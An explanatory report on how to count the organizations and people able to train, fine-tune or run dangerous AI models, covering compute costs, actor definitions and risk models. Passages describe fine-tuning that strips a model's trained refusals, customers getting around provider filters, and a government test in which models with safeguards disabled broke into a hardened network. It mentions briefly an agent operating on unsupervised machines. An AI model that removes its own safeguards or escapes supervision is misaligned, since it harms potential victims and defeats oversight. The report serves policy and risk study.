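# Counting the organizations and people able to train or run dangerous AI systems

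## What it takes to train, modify and run an AI model

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer systems that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. The most capable may be able to do serious harm, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Governments that want to regulate AI would like to know how many organizations and people could train, modify or run such a model. No official count exists. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, listed 81 of the largest models then known. They thought it would be useful to work out how many organizations could build such models, but left that outside their scope.

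Any estimate has to start from the chips, money, data and skill the work requires. These requirements are very different for making a model and for running one.

### Training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network containing billions of random numbers. The developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the numbers encode what the model can do. Developers usually then train the model further on worked examples and graded tasks, so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems.

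Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Copying the file takes hours at most, even though training on this scale is slow and expensive.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and large runs take between 10^23 and several times 10^26 of them. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

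FLOP totals mean little until one converts them into chips. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips never reach that rate for long, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer gets 40% of the peak and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

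10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 32,000 chips

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many, about 3,200.

The assumptions are reasonable but uncertain. Ninety days is in line with the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A developer willing to wait six months would need only 16,000 chips. For the 40%, Rahman and colleagues assumed between 30% and 50%, while Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used 15% to 35% for the H800, a variant with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips. At 20%, the requirement doubles to 64,000 chips. Lower numerical precision would reduce it, because the chips then work faster. The 32,000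 figure is probably accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Having this many chips was once remarkable. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, nearly fifty times what the example needs.

At 40% use, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so the cost of renting chips for the run rose from about $118 million to $163 million in five months. Buying the chips costs much more. Epoch AI gives a capital cost of $35 billion for a site equivalent to some 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including its share of the building and power supply. At that rate, 32,000 chips cost $1.6 billion, though the owner can use them again after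 the run.

Frontier models, the most capable of the day, now take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to running 160,000 H100s for 90 days. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the run cost $490 million. Leading developers rarely publish such details, so newer models may well have taken more compute.

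### What the final run leaves out

These prices cover only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared companies' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion total in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Salaries are an additional cost. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of development cost to research staff and only 2% to 6% to energy.

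Multiplying the price of a training run by five or ten would overstate the cost of entry for a follower. Much of the exploration goes into finding out what works, and a company that arrives later can learn that from publications, rumor or the behavior of existing models. It is uncertain whether followers do save money this way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

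Followers and smaller developers have produced strong models for far less than frontier models cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects figures for several open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The last column here uses a uniform price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Developer | Training text | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
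| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | about 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million (H200) | $12 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese company | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | not disclosed | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | US nonprofit | 6.1 trillion tokens | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.8 million |

By the conversion above, training DeepSeek V3 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4% of 10^26. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and many companies and universities could rent that many.

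Jernite and Luccioni (2026), in *AI's Never Just One Thing*, use such figures to dispute the public picture of AI as a field in which only giant companies take part. They put the computing cost of large open-weight models at $1.5 million to $35 million, compared with estimates of $218 million for Grok 3 and $334 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mid-sized models, they argue, cost no more than software projects that "hundreds if not thousands of companies" already pay for. They published the work through Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and has an interest in the conclusion, but they deliberately chose estimates that err on the high side. Their comparison of abilities is weaker. Cheaper models match expensive ones on many benchmarks, but often in narrow fields, so it remains unclear how they compare on the tasks that would make a model dangerous.

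Their estimates also cover mainly the final training run, though one of their examples includes data and staff. The American start-up Arcee reported a total cost of under $20 million for a model with 400 billion weights.

The cost of data and skill is harder to estimate. The raw text comes largely from the public internet, and open projects such as Olmo publish their training code, so neither is secret. But selecting good data and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks without the run failing take experienced engineers. Developers don't need to own the chips; MiniMax, by its own disclosures, did all its research computing on rented machines.

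### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It works the same way as the original training, but it starts from finished weights instead of random ones and uses far less data, often thousands or millions of examples. It can make a model better at a specialty such as mathematics or a particular language. It can also weaken or remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, which is why it matters for a count of dangerous actors.

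The cost of modifying a model depends on its size and on how much the actor wants to change. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), further training of a model with 8 billion weights took 38 hours on one server with eight H100s. Amazon's cloud service charges $47.76 an hour for such a server, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so the run would cost about $1,800, or about $700 at the long-contract price. Failed attempts would add to that. A larger project, which adapted a model with 70 billion weights to Southeast Asian languages, used 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $200,000.

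The last developer to work on a model may pay only a small part of the total cost of training it. Jernite and Luccioni estimate that the general model underlying VibeThinker, a small model, cost $410,000 to train, and that a further round of training on mathematics cost $25,000. Others paid for both stages and gave the results away. Weibo then spent $7,800, less than 2% of the total, to turn the resulting model into VibeThinker.

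Fine-tuning still takes some skill. The actor needs suitable examples or a way to grade the model's answers, and has to notice when training damages abilities the actor wants to keep. Free software handles much of the routine work.

### Running a model

To run a model, an actor loads its weights into the memory of one or more chips and uses the weights to process text. This requires no training data, but it does require enough memory to hold them. The smallest models fit on a phone, while the largest need a server.

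Running a model takes far less arithmetic than training it, mainly because it involves less text. DeepSeek V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens in training, while answering a question might take a thousand. Each training token also takes about three times as much arithmetic, because the software has to work backwards through the network to compute the corrections. An answer of that length therefore needs around one forty-billionth of the arithmetic used in training.

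*AgBench* (2026) lists a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.28 per million of output. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. An actor can also run the model privately. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running all 284 billion weights on a single server. The server's AMD chips had to unpack the model's compressed number format as they ran, and getting correct and fast output took considerable engineering. The job is easier on Nvidia chips, which most software supports. Renting a server with eight Nvidia H100s costs about $34,000 a month at Amazon's price, compared with $163 million for the 10^26 FLOP training run.

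*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that many more actors would have the resources to misuse one of the most advanced models than to create one, because these models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create but were "vastly cheaper" to use. Price changes since then have strengthened the argument. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier are rising 3.5-fold a year, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

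Running a model is cheap for a single user with a limited task. Anthropic, which trains models and serves them to many customers, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Hard problems can also require long chains of reasoning or many copies working at once, and every token adds to the cost. An actor with a few thousand dollars can run a capable model, but not on the scale of a large company.

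### Getting a model, and the records this leaves

An actor who did not train a model can still use one by downloading it, paying for access or stealing it. Downloading an open-weight model gives the actor full control, including the ability to fine-tune it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A provider that sells access keeps the weights on its own machines and can refuse requests or close accounts. Customers can still use the model's responses to help train their own models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Theft gives the same control as a download, and the owner may not know it happened. Leaks have a similar effect. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but users posted them on several websites within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

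Different sources record these activities. Model databases, such as Epoch AI's list of more than 3,200 systems, record who has announced a model and how much computation it probably took. Registries are official lists to which developers or providers must report themselves or their models. Chip sales figures and satellite images of data centers help show who has large amounts of computing power. Cloud companies have records of the customers who rent computing power, and a know-your-customer rule would require them to verify those customers' identities. Sites that host open-weight models count downloads and display the modified versions that users upload. Sales figures and hardware surveys cover machines in homes and offices, but they include many people who have never run a model.

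## Who counts as an actor and what counts as capable

Getting a total from these records requires deciding what to count. An actor is a person, organization or state that can decide on its own to train, fine-tune or run a model. The count is the number of actors that could carry out a stated activity, with a model above a stated level of danger, within a stated time. An analyst therefore has to choose the unit, the activity, the level of danger and the time allowed. Each choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude, so two careful estimates can differ widely without either being wrong.

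### How the four choices change the answer

Google is one actor if the unit is the company, but its technical report on the Gemini 1.5 model lists 1,135 contributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies together employed about 5,000 researchers. Few of them could run a project to develop a frontier model. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop one with a very large computing budget. Counting by state instead makes all the American companies one actor.

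The choice of which activity to count affects the total even more. In April 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users, more than 50,000 times Luan's figure. All of them could download an open-weight model, although many lacked the hardware to run a large one and some did not want to run one.

The count also depends on how dangerous a system must be to qualify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it has built. AISI had not yet run this test on other companies' models, so the result confirms the ability for only one developer. A lower threshold includes far more actors. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released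 in June 2026, got about as far in a simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. Anyone with a large enough server can run GLM-5.2, and safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

The bar for counting an actor as capable can also stay fixed or move with the frontier. Because frontier costs are rising and the price of any fixed level of ability is falling, the number of actors at the frontier could stay small for years while the number above a fixed level of danger grows quickly.

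The number of capable actors depends on how far ahead one looks. The best-studied comparison is nuclear weapons, where analysts have counted capable states since the 1970s. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reviews a 1977 study that put nine states within a year of a first bomb, fifteen others about four years away, and all the rest at least six years away. The count was therefore 9 within a year, 24 within about four years, and potentially every country over a longer period.

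AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a cyber ability that only a few companies have today will be available to anyone with a server within a year. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open-weight models will also match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Once these four choices are fixed, smaller disagreements affect the count much less. *Measured from the feed* (2026) counted laboratories that had trained and commercially released a video-generation model since 2024. The strict count was 27, and it stayed between 24 and 34 when research previews were included or discontinued products were left out.

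### Past activity, present ability, latent capability and intent

A list of known developers records who has already trained a model. An actor can train one now if it has the chips, data and staff and only needs to decide to do it. An actor has latent capability if it could train or run a model within a stated time but has not done so. Intent to cause harm is separate from capability, since an actor can intend harm without being able to train or run a model.

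The number of actors able to build something can be much larger than the number that have built it. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, but only 10 went on to acquire them. A list of nuclear-armed states would have missed about two-thirds of the capable ones, though treating all 31 as about to build a bomb would have been just as misleading.

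People easily confuse knowing how to build a weapon with being able to build one. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, provided they had the enriched uranium or plutonium. Sagan found that Greenpeace had turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons "in several months", which left out the hardest part, getting the uranium or plutonium.

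Academic counts had a related problem. One researcher found 34 states with latent nuclear capability in 1982, using indicators such as steel output, car manufacturing and uranium deposits. Another updated the list and found 48 in 1992, but he assumed that any state could buy uranium. His list left out North Korea, which had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from a reactor and went on to test a weapon in 2006. Sagan objects that both researchers measured general industry, for which data were easy to find, instead of the plants that produce bomb material.

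The equivalent mistake in AI would be to count computer science graduates or companies that advertise AI products. The scarce inputs for training are a large cluster and people who can keep it working. The main scarce input for running a model is a copy of the weights. It doesn't matter whether the actor could have produced these inputs alone. Sagan distinguishes latency, which is about speed, from self-sufficiency, and points out that every nuclear-armed state had some outside help.

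Latent capability also changes while an actor does nothing visible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Because chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, that falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. These numbers come from a calibrated model, not observation, but the mechanism is plausible, so an estimate of latent capability needs a date as well as a time limit.

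The count of capable actors should probably be a range. Sagan doubts that any single measure of nuclear latency (how quickly a state could build a weapon) can work, because states at the same technical stage move at different speeds for political and organizational reasons. AI companies differ in the same way.

Chip sales and download figures don't measure intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against speculation that treats capability as intent or assumes that it makes an attack practical. Most capable actors are businesses, universities and hobbyists with no interest in hurting anyone. Actors who do want to cause harm need more than a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and available time. The same model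 weights may be of little use to someone with none of these and very useful to a funded team.

### Actors, models, accounts and copies

Epoch AI lists more than 3,200 systems, but that figure can't be used as a count of actors, because one company can release dozens of models and thousands of actors can hold copies of one open-weight model. Counting accounts is no better, since one customer may open several and a whole company may share one.

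The number of running copies of a model depends mainly on how many chips are available, and an owner can start or stop them in minutes. One person who directs thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, is still one actor, but the copies affect how much that person can do. In AISI's network test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack cost $168 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks. An agent that kept operating on machines nobody supervised would be hard to fit into the definition of an actor, because no person or organization would be deciding what it did.

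### Hard cases

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer shows how a capable actor can go unnoticed. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. One of his business partners recalled that nobody took his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously. Liang founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the resulting cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100. By the same conversion as before, the cluster could complete a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If all of it was working before DeepSeek existed, High-Flyer had the hardware for a very large model while outsiders still saw it as a trading firm. It also had staff with AI experience. A list of AI developers would have missed High-Flyer, while a list of large chip owners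 would have included it along with many firms that never trained a language model.

After 2023 it is less obvious whether High-Flyer and DeepSeek are one actor or two. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said the fund set up a new company because its large models had no direct connection with finance. But High-Flyer supplied all the money, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, and Liang led both. Counting them as one actor is better for estimating how many independent decisions could lead to a dangerous model, because the two companies have only one decision-maker for large training runs.

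Whether a research lab inside a conglomerate counts as an actor can depend on the activity. Its director may be free to run or fine-tune models on the lab's machines but need the parent company's approval to spend $163 million on training. The lab is then an actor for running and fine-tuning models, but only the corporate group is an actor for training at that cost. Laws that require reporting have their own rules for which entity counts.

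Volunteers who pool their machines may each be unable to train a large model alone. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) includes decentralized development among five trends that weaken oversight based on large, visible clusters. Suppose 10,000 volunteers each contribute a computer one-tenth as fast as an H100. Together they have the nominal computing power of 1,000 H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is close to what was used to train DeepSeek V3. They would achieve far less than this because home internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data center. The group, or whoever coordinates it, counts as one actor for training. Once the model is finished, every member with a full copy of the weights and a suitable machine can run it without the others, so as many as 10,000 actors may be able to run it.

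Anyone who steals model weights or receives a copy of them belongs in a count of actors who can run dangerous models, but not in a count of developers.

Customers who can reach a model only through a provider's filters are harder to classify. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it still monitors. An ordinary customer cannot decide alone to use the model's full abilities, so that customer is not an actor for the unfiltered model. But filters sometimes fail, and someone who gets around them has some of those abilities until the provider notices. It makes sense to count filtered customers separately because their number matters if safeguards are weak.

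### Defining danger by training compute

The simplest rule treats every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as dangerous. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), governments like this approach because there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and data center operators may be able to verify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a limit on compute would still cover dangers nobody has thought of, which tests of ability can miss.

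Compute is an input, however, and is only loosely related to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls compute thresholds "an unreliable proxy for risk", though it acknowledges that they are easy to measure and available early. One problem is that training methods improve. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^24 in three years, below even a 10^25 threshold. Given the estimate's uncertainty, the figure could be anywhere from 9 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25.

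A model can also perform better when its user has it reason for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute. The California report concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Using them this way is also reasonable when counting developers, but they work less well for counting people who run models, because a capable open-weight model may fall below the threshold.

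### Defining danger by measured ability

The alternative is to test what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the threshold where access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. This is closer to what a count of dangerous actors is meant to measure, but it requires deciding which actors to consider and what tools they already had.

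Companies define dangerous capability differently, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their wording on biological weapons. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy calls for a convincing argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. A model that is little help to an expert could still cross a threshold written for novices.

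AISI's cyber test is a more concrete example. Its network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had none. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the encoded form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems. AISI gave the models the goal and no further guidance.

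GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, although AISI noted that more time or different instructions might have helped it. The successful models ran experiments and built some of their own tools. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both successful models. OpenAI says a model can receive that rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

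The test conditions limit how far this applies to real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what OpenAI or someone who stole the weights could do, not what an ordinary customer could. The test network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond. The network was small, used no cloud services and lacked some recent software updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

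These conditions mostly made the task easier than an attack on a well-defended company. But AISI did not try to find the models' upper limit, and it expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. In earlier tests, models completed more steps of an attack when their budget let them process more text. Whether an actor that has the model is capable therefore depends partly on how much it can spend on running it.

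### Why biology models need a different rule

Most thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP were set with large language models in mind. Specialized biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of general text, and some can propose new sequences with a desired property. They can be useful in a narrow field without training on the trillions of words that a chatbot needs. The California report lists this as a general weakness of compute thresholds, because different kinds of model use "vastly different amounts of training compute".

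The US government recognized the problem in its 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By the earlier conversion, 10^23 FLOP takes about 32 H100s for 90 days, or roughly $163,000 at the March 2026 rental price, which many university departments could afford. Applying the lower threshold to all models would cover many language models that pose no comparable danger.

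Even a separate threshold is a poor guide to what a particular biology model can do. That depends on its training data, for instance whether they include viruses that infect humans, and on whether its designs work in a laboratory. Testing the designs can be slow and may itself be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also notes that digital designs are much harder to track than nuclear material, and that the same models help scientists develop vaccines and diagnostics. Many users would also need considerable biological training to use the output. For these models, a count should combine evidence about training data and measured ability with an assumption about the user's expertise.

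### Which definition answers which question

| What to count | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | How many organizations have already done training on this scale? |
| Actors with the chips, data and staff to do so now | How many could start without acquiring anything else? |
| Actors that could do so within 12 months but have not | How many new developers could appear before a new rule takes effect? |
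| Corporate groups or states able to train such a model | How many separate decision-makers would an agreement have to include? |
| Actors able to fine-tune a particular open-weight model | How many could weaken its refusals or add a specialty? |
| Actors with the weights and hardware to run a model that passes a stated danger test | How many could use that ability without a provider's permission? |
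| Customers with filtered access to such a model | How many people could gain the ability if the filters failed? |
| Actors able to run a specified biology model and use its output | How many have both the tool and the expertise? |
| Capable actors that intend harm | How many might attempt an attack? |
| Copies running at one time | How much work could the existing actors do at once? |

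## How the number of actors bears on the risk

People count capable actors because they expect more of them to mean more danger. The simplest form of that argument is a probability calculation. Suppose N actors could each cause a disaster, each does so in a given year with probability p, and none affects the others. The chance that one actor causes no disaster is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them cause none is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

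1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, ten actors create a yearly risk of about 1%, a hundred about 9.5%, and a thousand about 63%. While the risk is small, it is close to N × p, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles it. As the risk grows, each extra actor adds less to the chance of at least one disaster, though still adding to the expected number. In this formula, adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so ten actors over ten years carry the same risk as a hundred over one.

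The 0.1% is only an example, since nobody has a reliable value of p for AI. The formula also assumes that all actors are alike and independent, that p stays fixed as their number grows, and that AI accounts for all of p. None of these assumptions holds for real actors, and some are far from true.

### A few actors can carry most of the risk

If actors differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster, the total risk is one minus the product of their individual chances of not causing one. For example, ten actors that each have a 1% chance per year and 990 that each have a one-in-a-million chance together create a yearly risk of 9.65%. Removing the 990 safer actors would cut the count by 99% but lower the risk only to 9.56%, while removing the ten riskier ones would lower it to 0.1%.

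Some kinds of cybercrime are concentrated among a few actors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk of AI-assisted attacks into factors, including the number of actors and how many attempts each makes a year. According to its record of expert discussions, the top eight initial access brokers, criminals who sell entry to hacked networks, account for 80% of all listings. In such a market, identifying those eight helps the police more than an accurate count of all the brokers.

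Intent is one reason for such differences. An actor's p is the chance that the actor tries to cause a disaster multiplied by the chance that the attempt would succeed. Suppose one in a million of Hugging Face's 8 million users would try. That gives eight attempts, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the risk is about 8%. If better models raise the chance of success to 50%, the risk is over 99%, although the number of users and their intentions haven't changed.

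### The few who would want destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, whether from hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen. He reasons that a randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to cause such destruction, so a large enough group of capable people will almost certainly include some who do.

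The number of actors needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm one attack can do. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The number of actors matters less when ordinary motives are enough to cause a disaster. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of them poses little risk. But if each fears that the others will strike first, even a handful is dangerous. The leading AI developers and the states behind them are closer to the second case, so their incentives probably matter more than whether there are five or eight of them.

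Bostrom considers it an open question whether such an easily used weapon will be invented, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it won't.

### Shared causes

Actors also influence one another and depend on the same things. Suppose nobody has a workable method of attack in nine years out of ten, and someone publishes one in the tenth. Each of a thousand actors then has a 1% chance of using it successfully. The average p is still 0.1%, but the yearly risk is now about 10% rather than 63%. The expected number of disasters is still one a year, because about ten happen in the bad year. Treating actors as independent can overstate the chance of any disaster in a given year and understate how many disasters defenders must handle at once.

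Open-weight models create this kind of link, because thousands of people may run the same model and learn the same way to misuse it. Imitation creates another. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would put the idea in people's minds everywhere.

### What defenders gain and what AI adds

The value of p can fall while N rises, because defenders can use the same models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of automated tools that find software flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

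In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers often have the advantage. A pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and the software that runs power grids and water plants may go years without a security update because the equipment has to keep running or the supplier has gone out of business. Their account conflicts less with Kapoor and Narayanan's than it seems to, since Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is easier to defend, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

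An actor may also have been dangerous before AI. Suppose each of a thousand actors independently had a 0.1% chance of causing harm in a given year without a model and a 0.12% chance with one. The chance that at least one of them would cause harm that year would rise from 63% to 70%. Attributing the full 70% to AI would overstate its effect tenfold, because AI added only 7 percentage points.

In the ransomware discussions, some experts doubted that AI would help established groups much, since they already have the skills. Some thought the hardest step for newcomers was getting a ransomware gang to accept them as a partner, which is not a technical problem. One gang, LockBit, asked prospective partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to skip the gangs and use old, freely available code.

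The evidence on biological weapons is similarly mixed. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that some models without safeguards outperformed experts on many virology tests in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how. A written test can't measure how well a model makes up for a lack of laboratory experience, so the increase in p remains very uncertain.

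### The unilateralist's curse

A disaster can happen even if nobody wants one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action without the others' consent. Each member judges the value of the action with some random error. A harmful action still happens if even one member overrates it enough, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group. In AI, the group might be twenty developers who are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model. If nineteen refuse and one publishes, the model is still available to everyone.

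Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the members' errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member wrongly thinks the action worthwhile if their error exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With p = 16% in the earlier formula, the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four members, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and his co-authors give historical examples. By the late 1970s four governments probably knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

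The same problem affects agreements that any party can spoil. If each party has an independent 10% chance of refusing, a treaty that needs five parties fails 41% of the time, and one that needs twenty fails 88% of the time.

A careful actor can correct for the curse by asking how good the action is likely to be if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, members of a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and members of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticizes the common belief that the curse affects every kind of agent. But the correction usually requires knowing roughly how many others could act, so a count would also be useful to developers. Groups can also agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different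 organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done good. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The historical record is also weak evidence about actions that could kill millions, because few individuals have ever been able to take them.

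It is unclear how strongly the unilateralist's curse applies to AI developers. They read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent, which weakens the curse. They also stand to profit from releasing models, which pushes their errors toward release.

### Races between developers

Competition could also raise p itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, capability decides the race and choosing a lower safety level helps little.

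Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

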